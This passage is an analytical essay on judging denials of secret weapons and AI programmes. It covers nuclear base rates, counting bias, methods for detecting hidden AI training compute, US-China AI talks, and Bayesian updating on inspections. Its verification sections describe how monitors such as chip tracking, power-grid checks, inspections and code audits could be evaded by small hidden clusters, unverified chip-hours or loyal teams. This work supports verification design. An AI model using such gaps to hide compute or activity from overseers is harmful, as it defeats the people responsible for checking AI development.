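
The studies counted different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Montgomery and Mount looked only at countries suspected of trying to build a bomb, which leaves out the easiest cases to get right, the countries that analysts correctly judged to be doing nothing. The worldwide forecasts were about the future, while Bollfrass also considered how well agencies tracked programmes that already existed. An agency could easily predict that too many countries will want a bomb in ten years and still fail to notice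 how far an existing programme has got.

Bollfrass also argues that official inquiries and news investigations bring failures to light but rarely record routine accuracy, which is also true of assurances.

### Four secret nuclear efforts since 1991

Another approach is to count secret programmes and divide by the number of years. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, needed such a rate for a mathematical model of whether technology will make secret nuclear programmes easier to hide or easier to find. They listed four clear clandestine efforts that the world had uncovered since 1991:

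- Iraq's uranium enrichment before the Gulf War
- Iran's undeclared enrichment and heavy-water plants, revealed in 2002
- the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar, which Israel destroyed in 2007
- North Korea's renewed programme, after a freeze from 1994 to 2002.

Four cases in the 34 years from 1991 to 2024 come to about 0.12 a year (Allison and Herzog give 0.11), or one every eight or nine years. The Iraqi and North Korean programmes had begun before 1991, and without them the rate falls to 0.06. Allison and Herzog also estimated the rate by assuming that about ten technologically advanced countries each had a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a secret programme in any year. This gives 0.05, which they used in the model.

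The two methods give similar answers, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The 0.5 per cent is an assumption, and the first method's result depends heavily on which cases are counted. Libya gave up a secret centrifuge programme in 2003, and South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built bombs. Libya could be left out because it was far from having a weapon, and South Africa because it had already dismantled its bombs. Including both would raise the rate to about 0.18 a year, three times the lower figure.

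The first method also has a deeper problem, because it counts the secret programmes that were discovered, while the model should use the number attempted. If the world finds 90 per cent of secret programmes, four discoveries suggest that it has missed about half a programme on average. If it finds only half, it has probably missed another four. We cannot tell from the four discoveries alone which rate is right.

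Allison and Herzog take their figure of about 90 per cent from the IAEA, which aims for roughly that chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material. From this they infer that inspectors would miss about 10 per cent of undeclared enrichment. But the IAEA's figure is a target, not a measured success rate, and it applies to material that inspectors already know about, so it would not have covered Iraq's secret enrichment.

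Even in the model, the chance of detection varies with how far the technology for finding programmes is ahead of the technology for hiding them, measured on an invented scale. The lead starts at 30 points, which makes detection almost certain. The chance drops to 90 per cent only when the lead has shrunk to about five points. Allison and Herzog say they built the model to compare policies, not to predict the future. It is reasonable for that purpose, but it is not evidence that the world catches nine in ten secret programmes.

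### Technologies that people seem to have left alone

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical concerns. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. A longer list of plausible cases, which the group has not investigated, includes the genetic engineering of humans and various weapons.

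According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers found candidate technologies by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, then answered a set of questions about each promising case. The published method does not include a search for secret projects to develop them.

This matters little for the three cases investigated. A country can hardly hide a nuclear power station that supplies its cities, and a company that infected volunteers in secret could not use the results to get a vaccine approved. Someone might hide a small geoengineering experiment, but spraying enough particles to cool the planet would leave traces that scientists in other countries could measure.

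Secrecy is a much more serious problem for weapons. Someone listing examples of technological restraint in 1978 might well have included Soviet biological weapons. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concedes that governments and companies will do things widely seen as unethical if they think they can get away with it, and gives the Soviet programme as the best example.

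Two of the other plausible cases, human genetic engineering and chlorofluorocarbons (industrial gases that damage the ozone layer), have already had secret exceptions. He Jiankui attempted the first. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one chlorofluorocarbon, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although a treaty had banned its production. They could discover this without an insider because the gas spreads through the air. A secret laboratory or computer program may leave nothing comparable to measure.

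The main doubt raised in the AI Impacts article is instead whether anyone was strongly tempted to pursue geoengineering. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but those benefits would be spread around the world, and no single government or company could collect most of them. If so, it is easier to believe that nobody is secretly doing it, but the case is weaker evidence of how people behave when they could keep the gains.

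### Why the counts do not give a rate of lying

The record leaves out undiscovered lies and unrecorded truths, which can distort a count. Suppose that 100 governments deny having a forbidden programme, and 20 of them are lying. Ten of the lies come out, and ten stay hidden. Inspectors thoroughly confirm five of the 80 true denials, and nobody records the rest. The record would then show that 10 of 15 denials were false, or two-thirds, when the actual share was one-fifth.

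| Cases a historian can count | False | True | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 denials | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| All except the hidden lies | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| All except the unrecorded true denials | 20 | 5 | 80% |
| Only the exposed lies and confirmed true denials | 10 | 5 | 67% |

Governments look more honest than they are when their lies go undiscovered, and less honest when their true denials go unconfirmed. A real historian usually has only figures like those in the last row and does not know how many cases are missing from either column. If inspectors had confirmed 40 of the true denials instead of five, the historian would have found 10 false denials out of 50, or 20 per cent. That happens to be the correct rate, but the historian could not have known it.

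Many true denials have probably gone unrecorded. Kaplow, in *Research*, a summary of his work on nuclear proliferation, describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as having near-universal membership and high levels of compliance. Most members have therefore been giving true assurances for decades, and few people have written about them. Kaplow also found that members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when others had committed more violations recently. If cheating encourages more cheating, the rate of false assurances can change over time, and even a perfect count of past cases might not match the current rate.

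The result also depends on what counts as a programme. Hymans, a political scientist, counts 17 "dedicated" nuclear weapons projects, meaning those that followed a clear decision by a country's top leaders to produce a bomb. *Misunderestimation* refers to 25 states that tried to develop one. A looser definition that includes early steps towards a bomb raises the number to about 35. Between 40 and 50 countries have the industry and expertise to try to build a bomb, so the share that had a programme could be well under half or more than two-thirds. These figures don't measure how often countries lied, because several of the countries never promised to do without the bomb.

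The range is even wider for biological weapons. Rhodesia's programme in the 1970s may have had a technical staff of one scientist and perhaps a technician, while the Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet each counts as one programme. In the invented example, if five of the ten exposed liars had only a project of Rhodesia's size, a historian who thought those projects too small to count would reclassify the five denials as true. The share of false denials in the last row would then fall from 67 to 33 per cent without any new evidence.

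## What it would take to verify that no hidden AI project exists

A weapons programme as small as Rhodesia's is hard to classify, and an AI project that small would be hard even to find, though it might still matter. Whether one government can verify that another has no secret AI project therefore depends largely on how small a project the first government wants to rule out.

Suppose two countries agreed not to train AI models beyond a certain size. Inspectors would have to check that each country was using its declared chips as it claimed, and that it had no undeclared ones. Looking for undeclared chips raises the same completeness problem the IAEA faced with uranium in Iraq and South Africa.

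### What outsiders can observe

The chip supply chain is the most promising place to start, because so few companies are in it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new AI chip and follow it to a data centre.

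They would also need to find the chips that already exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this remainder too. That would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could not be much bigger than that.

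This limit is useful but very loose. About 20,000 H100 chips running constantly for two years could perform 10²⁷ calculations, the highest limit on a training run in any proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. If the missing chips were as powerful as H100s, a million would be enough for fifty such clusters. One owner is unlikely to have them all, but the chip count alone cannot rule that out.

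Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is or who is renting it. Epoch has traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings, though it looked only for the largest sites.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or a big chiller plant, which look out of place on a building of 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres and tested it on a sample. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

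Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owners are not hiding them. A hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Spending and staffing can also reveal a hidden project. Investigators can follow payments for chips, rented computers and staff. Scher thinks the number of people with skills relevant to frontier AI is probably in the tens of thousands, although it could be thousands or tens of millions depending on who is included. A government could plausibly notice if several leading specialists stopped publishing and took jobs that nobody could describe.

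### Finding one site among thousands

Inspectors seldom have time to visit every building that might hold a forbidden site, but they can choose some at random. Suppose there are N possible buildings, k of them hold forbidden sites, and inspectors visit n. If they always recognise a forbidden site when they see one, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of groups of n buildings that inspectors could choose from all N. C(N−k, n) is the number of those groups that contain no forbidden site. The fraction is therefore the chance that the inspectors miss every forbidden site.

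With 1,000 buildings and ten forbidden sites, about 260 inspections give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one forbidden site. With a single forbidden site, the same chance requires 950 inspections. A project spread over many sites is much easier to detect because inspectors need to find only one of them.

If inspectors had only an even chance of recognising a forbidden site when they visited it, they would need about 520 visits to have the same chance of catching at least one of the ten. If there were only one forbidden site, they would have just a 50 per cent chance of catching it even if they visited all 1,000 buildings.

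Electricity records can help inspectors decide where to go. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines how well this would work in the United States. The smallest site it considers has 16 H100 chips. That is about the largest cluster anyone could own without registering it under a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that has proposed an international halt to developing superintelligent AI.

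With cooling, 16 chips use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Few businesses use electricity so steadily. In one collection of meter data, only six of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts were that steady, so a site with its own meter would usually stand out. Power companies already look for similar patterns. BC Hydro in Canada used meters and sensors on its power lines to find cannabis growers stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Parshall estimates that a typical grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts.

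A hidden site that shares a meter with a large business is harder to spot. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to mask 16 chips, so inspectors would have to visit a sample of them. The table shows how many visits he estimates they would need for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years. The last column gives the worst case for inspectors, allowing for hidden sites of different sizes.

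| Calculations in the secret training run | 16-chip sites required | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 | 6,750 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year, so a government could manage most of these numbers. But MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the smallest run in the table. A run of that size would need only about two 16-chip sites, and by the same arithmetic inspectors would have to make roughly 90,000 visits a year.

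Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the meters and never overlook a site, and he excludes sites that generate their own power. These assumptions are reasonable for a government looking for a private company's secret project on its own territory. They are doubtful when the suspect is a foreign government, which may control the power companies and can turn inspectors away.

How good the inspections need to be also depends on how strongly a government is tempted to cheat. In a standard model that Parshall cites, cheating is worthwhile only if:

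chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 50 per cent chance of being caught is enough to deter a rational government if it would gain as much from a secret AI system as it would lose from the penalty. If its leaders think the gain would be 19 times the loss, inspectors need a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how states could check one another's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. They break the problem into four questions:

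- Did the declared chips produce the models and outputs that their owner says they did?
- Do the models, data and code have the properties that the agreement requires?
- Can the owner account for all the work done at its known data centres?
- Are there hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips?

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They think any one layer could verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it.

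| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Unsolved technical problems, and states may distrust the chips' suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and other instruments help estimate total computing, while trusted computers rerun some of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and states need to build the trusted computers |
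| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people can lie without being caught |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

States could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation. The three technical layers need much more work, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

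Several layers of verification are better than one if they fail for different reasons. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 50% chance of missing a secret project, and those chances were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But they all depend partly on what the project's staff say and do, so a small, loyal team might evade all three. Sensors work whether or not staff are loyal, but those in a declared data centre cannot detect chips in another building.

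### Following chips and counting their hours

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for MIRI, recommend tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Developers are learning to train one model across many data centres, so a forbidden training run may not need a large building. To check that nobody is carrying out such a run, inspectors would take these steps:

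1. They visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. New chips might eventually report their own locations, by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world.
2. They exclude chips that could not contribute to a large training run.
3. They require each remaining data centre to keep a register of its work. To check the register, they rerun some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust.
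4. They calculate whether the chips had enough unverified time for a forbidden run.

The final step resembles uranium accounting and has a similar weakness. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 95 per cent of that time, 360,000 chip-hours remain unverified, equivalent to 500 chips running all month. For an owner of a dozen such data centres, the unverified time would be equivalent to 6,000 chips.

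Another method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Each group could still run a model that answers users' questions, which requires moving little data in or out, but could not efficiently join a large training run. This may be easier than checking every job, because inspectors would not need to see a company's code.

Most of the methods in the report need years of research. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology, since an inspector can count chips that cannot yet transmit their locations. This is a sensible answer to the technical problem, but it is politically difficult because the governments that most distrust each other would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

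Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including these two studies. The proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become unmanageable first, because better methods will let developers do more with fewer chips. If governments tracked all new chips from the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, but any they missed would remain untracked.

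### Research on eight chips

Even a complete count of large clusters would leave out much of AI research. About half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher puts the corresponding limit on total computation at around 10²¹ calculations, which eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could do in about four days.

Physical inspection can find chips, but it cannot show what they were used for. Eight chips is half the number at the smallest site in Parshall's study, and MIRI's draft would not require their owner to register them, so an inspector who found them would have found nothing illegal. To show that the owner had broken a ban on research, the inspector would need to know what the chips had been calculating, perhaps during a few days the previous month.

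However, a country that secretly discovered a new technique would still have to train a model with it to build a dangerous AI system. The benefits of some of the most important advances depend on the scale of the training run, and a large run would require the chips that inspectors count.

But discoveries also reduce the number of chips required. After several years of secret research, a country might be able to train a dangerous model on a cluster that was too small to worry anyone when the agreement began. Governments would then have to lower the limit and look for smaller sites.

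Scher therefore thinks that an agreement would need to restrict research as well as chips. He lists 28 mechanisms in four groups, five of which help to prevent violations instead of detecting them:

- **Covert projects (8):** whistleblowers, intelligence on known suspects, intelligence to find unknown ones, interviews, international search warrants, orders from leaders to comply, lie detection and sting operations.
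- **Organisations that declare themselves (12):** AI review of computer code, resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, monitoring of chip design tools, monitoring of chip factories, signed statements from several employees, advance approval of research plans, review before publication, education of researchers, record-keeping, tests for unexplained improvements in AI models, and controlled workplaces.
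- **Declared chips (5):** checks on training methods, on the output of AI models, on training data and on experiments, and restrictions that let chips run only approved models.
- **Non-proliferation (3):** preventing the development of AI systems that can do AI research, preventing their spread, and preventing the spread of advanced algorithms and data.

The longest group of mechanisms covers organisations that inspectors already know about. Only the first eight mechanisms deal directly with undeclared projects, and nearly all of these depend on people.

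### What insiders, interviews and audits could add

Insiders can reveal a project even if it uses few chips, and the chance that one of them will depends on how many people know about it. If each person who knows had a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, a project known to 100 people would have about an 87 per cent chance of being exposed within a year, compared with 18 per cent for a project known to ten.

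A secret training run across many sites might involve quite a few people. Parshall estimates that 130 small sites would need one or two technicians working full time on repairs alone. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice the unusual equipment. A few researchers with eight chips would need hardly any help from such workers.

Governments could encourage insiders to report hidden AI projects. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter more than money where revealing a state secret could mean prison. Even so, fourteen years passed between the Soviet Union's assurance about germ weapons and the first defection by a senior insider. AI is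 advancing too quickly for governments to rely on a warning that takes that long.

Interviews let inspectors question insiders who have not come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. For AI, Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. But a researcher is unlikely to reveal a government's secret project while one of its officials is in the room. Projects may also keep secrets from their own staff. Many Soviet scientists could have truthfully denied knowing about a weapons programme.

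Inspectors could work full time inside AI companies, as American nuclear regulators have done at power stations since 1978. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who could question employees and examine hardware would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. This is plausible for a large run at a company they can enter, but much less so for a laboratory whose location they don't know. Even at a known company, an inspector might miss a small experiment among thousands of legitimate ones.

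An AI system could examine a company's code and experimental records and tell human inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would need to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the system. This method would be a useful check on declared work, but it could not show that nobody was working elsewhere.

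Inspectors would need the right to follow up on leads from auditors or insiders. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice "challenge inspections" anywhere in a member state, which the state has no right to refuse. No state has ever asked for one. An AI agreement could copy that rule, but governments would have to be willing to use it.

Relying on people to report secret projects may also become harder as AI does more of the research. METR found that AI was probably already responsible for most of the recent speed-up in progress at Anthropic. An AI system that replaces 50 researchers leaves 50 fewer people who could report a secret project. However, Scher notes that governments could monitor AI systems more closely than people while raising fewer legal and moral objections. They could do this only with systems they knew about, though.

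Insiders are still the best available source of evidence about projects too small to see from outside. Protecting them requires few resources and no new technology. But the absence of a whistleblower is weak evidence that no small team exists.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

President Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026. They agreed to talk regularly about its risks and benefits, and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

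*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both governments' statements. They are almost identical, except that the White House uses its preferred term for AI, "Super Intelligence." Neither passage limits AI development, so inspectors would have nothing to verify, and neither mentions inspections, exchanges of data about chips, or any other form of verification.

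On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the channel would let each alert the other to serious incidents (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The talks involved no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

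Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other. But it relies on each government to report its own incidents, and a government with a secret project would have a strong reason not to report an accident there. Exchanging testing methods may be more useful for verification in the long run, because if the two countries ever agreed to limit what AI models can do, they would need tests whose results both accepted.

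The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", but did not specify what these were.

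The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise about conduct would be even harder to check than a limit on chips. A foreign inspector allowed to watch a military exercise might see an officer approve each decision, but could not tell whether the officer would have time to do so in a war, or whether the software could act without approval.

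## How far an assurance should move a forecast or a policy

Nobody can yet check what Trump and Xi promised about military decisions. Forecasters and governments still have to decide how much to believe such statements, and a short calculation can help them.

### A worked example

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has a secret weapons programme. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

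new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is defined as in the mousetrap example, so in the table below it is the first percentage divided by the second. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability.

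The table applies the rule to three pieces of evidence, starting from 20 per cent each time. Almost every government would deny having a programme, whether or not it had one. The weaker inspection has a 30 per cent chance of finding a programme if there is one, and the stronger has a 90 per cent chance. Each has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm if there is none.

| Evidence | Probability if there is a programme | Probability if there is none | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
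|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | 98% | 99% | 0.99 | 19.8% |
| Weaker inspection finds nothing | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 15.6% |
| Stronger inspection finds nothing | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 2.6% |

These figures are invented, but they show how little a bare denial should change an estimate. Inspections can also raise false alarms. If the stronger inspection raised an alarm, the likelihood ratio would be 90 ÷ 5, or 18, and the estimate would rise to 82 per cent, which would still leave nearly one chance in five that the country was innocent.

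The result also depends on the starting estimate. Allison and Herzog assume a 0.5 per cent chance of a secret nuclear programme per country per year, which implies a chance of about 5 per cent for one country over ten years and about 40 per cent for at least one of ten countries over the same period. Two analysts who agree on how reliable the inspectors are can still disagree about the country if they start from different estimates. After a clean result from the stronger inspection, an analyst who began at 5 per cent would be at 0.6 per cent, while one who began at 50 per cent would be at 9.5 per cent.

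An analyst should publish the starting estimate along with the conclusion. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on catching forbidden uses of AI in academic writing, recommends reporting the prior assumptions, the evidence used, the evidence missing and the resulting probability. Intelligence agencies could use the same format.

### Repeating the same inspection

If one clean inspection lowers the estimate to 2.6 per cent, a second would lower it to 0.3 per cent and a third to 0.03 per cent only if each had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding the programme. The chances are not independent when inspectors miss a site because it is in a mountain they are not allowed to enter, since they will miss it again next year.

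Suppose that one programme in ten is impossible for inspectors to find, and that each visit has a 90 per cent chance of finding any of the others.

| Clean inspections in a row | Estimate if every programme is within reach | Estimate if one in ten is beyond reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2.5% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 2.4% |

The last column cannot fall below about 2.4 per cent. At the start there was an 80 per cent chance of no programme and a 2 per cent chance (a tenth of 20 per cent) of a programme beyond the inspectors' reach. Inspections would be clean in both cases, so even if they rule out every other possibility, the chance of a programme is still 2 ÷ 82, or about 2.4 per cent.

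A different kind of evidence could lower the estimate further. If an insider would have had an even chance of exposing a programme beyond the inspectors' reach, and none has come forward, the estimate falls from 2.4 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares such combinations to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the holes in another. After two or three inspections that find nothing, a government would probably do better to spend its money on protecting informants than on another visit to the same buildings.

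### When words carry weight

A statement on its own can still be good evidence if guilty parties would hesitate to make it. Suppose lying is risky enough that only 60 per cent of parties with a programme would deny having one, and the rest would refuse to comment. If 95 per cent of innocent parties would also deny it, a denial lowers the estimated chance of a programme from 20 per cent to 13.6 per cent, a bigger change than the weaker inspection produced.

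The expected cost of a lie is the penalty multiplied by the chance of exposure. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, California's maximum penalty of $1 million comes to only $100,000. A false statement to investors could cost a company far more. Inspections and whistleblower protection make exposure more likely, so they also make denials more believable.

A speaker that has admitted damaging facts about itself before deserves more belief, especially if nobody else was about to reveal them, as when OpenAI disclosed that its automatic shut-off had failed. An admission made after the evidence is already out, such as Iraq's in July 1995 that it had made biological agents, counts for much less.

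A claim also deserves more weight if it is specific enough that someone could show it to be false, like Google's statement that it had "terminated" its Chinese search engine. But it has to be specific about what listeners want to know, because a speaker can use precise words to evade a question, as Flock did with the word "contract".

To support a claim that it has slowed AI development, a company could publish how it divides its computing capacity. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company do this by logging every job on its chips. In the paper's illustration, research to make models more capable takes 66 per cent of a company's compute normally and 20 per cent during a slowdown. If the company reported 20 per cent and an employee knew that the true figure was 60, the employee would have a specific false statement to expose. But Dean and Larsen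 think the basic version of their scheme could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat during one. They estimate that tougher auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough to expose a fake slowdown, though perhaps not a small secret project.

### Promises that lapse

A clean inspection is evidence about the present, but forecasts are usually about the future. If a company has a 10 per cent chance of dropping a pledge each year, the chance that the pledge survives five years is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent. After ten years it is 35 per cent.

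Suppose the stronger inspection has just found nothing, and the chance of a programme today is therefore 2.6 per cent. The party still has a 41 per cent chance of dropping its pledge within five years. If half of the parties that drop a pledge start a programme within those five years, the chance that this party will have started one by then is between 22 and 23 per cent. That is higher than the analyst's estimate before the inspection.

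The risk probably varies from year to year. Google kept its pledge on AI weapons on its website for more than six years, and in that time such work became more valuable and more acceptable to its leaders. A forecaster should watch for a new chief executive, a large government contract or a rival's breakthrough, and raise the yearly risk estimate when one appears.

Treaties also lapse. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* discusses a proposed agreement between the United States and China. Its designers estimated a 48 per cent chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk is spread evenly, it is about 6 per cent a year, and the agreement has a 72 per cent chance of lasting five years without collapsing or becoming seriously impaired.

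### Secret projects in AI forecasts

Friedman criticises Plan A, the main proposal in *AI 2040*, which the research group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way), and they delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies make all their AI research public, and each country keeps the ability to destroy the other's computers. The group recommends Plan A but does not predict it. According to Friedman, its individual authors give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance.

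Plan A, unusually, puts numbers on cheating. It estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China makes a competent effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States carries out its side competently too. The secret project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of those do AI research, so the project has about one two-hundredth as much compute as open research.

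The group therefore puts the chance that a secret project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough to win at less than 10 per cent. This figure assumes that a secret project exists. If the chance of that were 20 per cent, the chance of a winning secret project would be below 2 per cent. The plan could therefore still work even if China's assurance were false. How much inspectors contribute depends on how the figure breaks down. A project with a 20 per cent chance of staying hidden and a 50 per cent chance of being fast enough has a 10 per cent chance overall, and so does one that is almost sure to stay hidden but has only about a 10 per cent chance of being fast enough. In the second case, inspectors would contribute almost nothing, and the plan would rely on the project's shortage of chips.

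A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might cheat anyway, because an agreement that slowed America would benefit China even if its secret project failed. This is a fair criticism of the claim that a project so unlikely to succeed would not be worth trying. But the agreement would also slow China's open research, and China would risk losing its computers if the Americans found the project.

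Smuggling gives an idea of how many chips can be diverted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. The middle estimate was 660,000, more than the secret project has in Plan A. Indictments and news investigations pointed to nearly 300,000, less than half that number. However, many of the smuggled chips could be in ordinary commercial data centres rather than secret projects. Plan A's designers still expect a secret project to advance slowly, because it would have far less compute than open research.

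That expectation assumes that progress will keep requiring a great deal of compute. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader asked what would happen if somebody discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence and both governments knew of it. Each could then run it in secret, and the deal would last only if both were too frightened to do so. Another reader thought that about 90 per cent of progress in AI methods depends on large amounts of compute, which would make such a discovery less likely. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post on further research, wrote that members of the team behind the plan had different intuitions about covert projects and remained substantially uncertain.

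Each question in a forecasting contest needs a public source to settle it, and for work inside an AI company the only source may be the company itself. If a contest had asked in late September 2026 whether OpenAI would resume training its most capable models by 15 October, and had relied on OpenAI's announcements for the answer, the question would have closed as "no", although training had resumed on 1 October.

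A forecaster who understood this might have thought there was a 90 per cent chance that training would resume in time, but only a 30 per cent chance that, if it did, OpenAI would promptly say so. The right forecast for the contest would then have been 27 per cent. Anyone who took that as the chance that training would resume would have greatly underestimated it. Organisers can reduce the problem by asking about the event and the announcement separately, and by waiting some months before settling the question about the event.

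### Matching the evidence to the cost of a mistake

A forecaster only has to be accurate, but a government has to act, and it can be wrong in two ways. It can take a precaution against a programme that does not exist, or it can fail to take one against a programme that does. If it wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible, it should act when:

chance of a programme > cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

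The costs in this table are as invented as the 20 per cent, but they show how much the threshold can vary.

| Decision | Cost of acting needlessly, compared with cost of failing to act | Act if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| Improve defences, such as vaccines or computer security | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Restrict sales of key equipment | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Bomb the suspected sites | 9 to 1 | 90% |

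After a bare denial, the analyst's estimate of 19.8 per cent justifies better defences and trade restrictions. A clean result from the weaker inspection lowers the estimate to 15.6 per cent, which still justifies both measures. A clean result from the stronger inspection would allow the government to lift the trade restrictions, but not to neglect its defences. If the stronger inspection raised an alarm instead, the estimate would rise to 82 per cent, which would still not justify bombing.

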